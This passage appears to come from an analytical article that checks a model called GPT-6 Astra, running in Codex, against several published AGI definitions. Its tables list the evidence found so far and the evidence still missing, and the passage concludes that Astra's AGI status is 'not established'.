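| *Levels of AGI* | At least Emerging | Competent needs the median skilled adult's results on most tasks |
| *A Definition of AGI*: full marks in ten domains | Very probably no | The model doesn't store what it learns, and notes don't count as a full substitute |
| ARC Prize: acquires any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not established | The evidence covers only puzzle games |
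| Forrester: first stage of AGI | Yes | The standard allows one domain, short-lived learning and close supervision |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Not met at launch, as far as Marcus knew | He knew of no success at any task |

The Charter row is surprising, since OpenAI wrote that standard and has the best access to the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the launch results don't include one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work. Artificial Analysis ran a similar test, GDPval-AA, on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Astra ranked considerably lower on it than GPT-5.6 Sol had, according to Live Science. A ranking of models can't show whether either one outperforms people, but it doesn't support a claim that Astra has passed the Charter's threshold.

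### The verdict under the drafted definition

This section uses the drafted definition, which treats AGI as a matter of degree, to judge whether Astra in Codex is an AGI agent. The table omits the definition's seventh clause because that clause only limits what the label implies.

| Clause | Evidence so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System | Astra in Codex, September 2026 | A full list of tools and permissions |
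| 2. Agency | Acts on software, responds to results and keeps track of its goal | The test with a disabled tool |
| 3. Breadth | Good results in several unrelated domains | Unpublished tasks with scores from skilled adults, including a domain the tester draws at random |
| 4. Independence | Asks before consequential decisions | A count of mistakes that people had to correct |
| 5. Profile | Better than the median person at learning puzzle games | Results for a representative sample of adults on each faculty |
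| 6. Evidence | High scores on private puzzle games | Altered versions of the tasks used for clause 3 |
| 8. Control | ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis ran some tests | An independent tester for the rest |

The verdict is "not established". Astra would probably pass clauses 2 and 3 because it already does many kinds of work. Clause 4 is less certain, because a task counts as failed if someone has to rescue it, and Astra still seems to make many mistakes in ordinary office work, judging by AutomationBench.

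Clause 5 requires Astra to have a severe gap in at least one faculty. Memory is the most likely candidate. If Astra loses Monday's instruction by Friday even with its notes saved, it has such a gap and will count as an AGI agent if it also passes the other clauses. If the notes work well and no other faculty is that weak, Astra will oddly fail for having too few gaps, because the definition was written for systems with only some human abilities.
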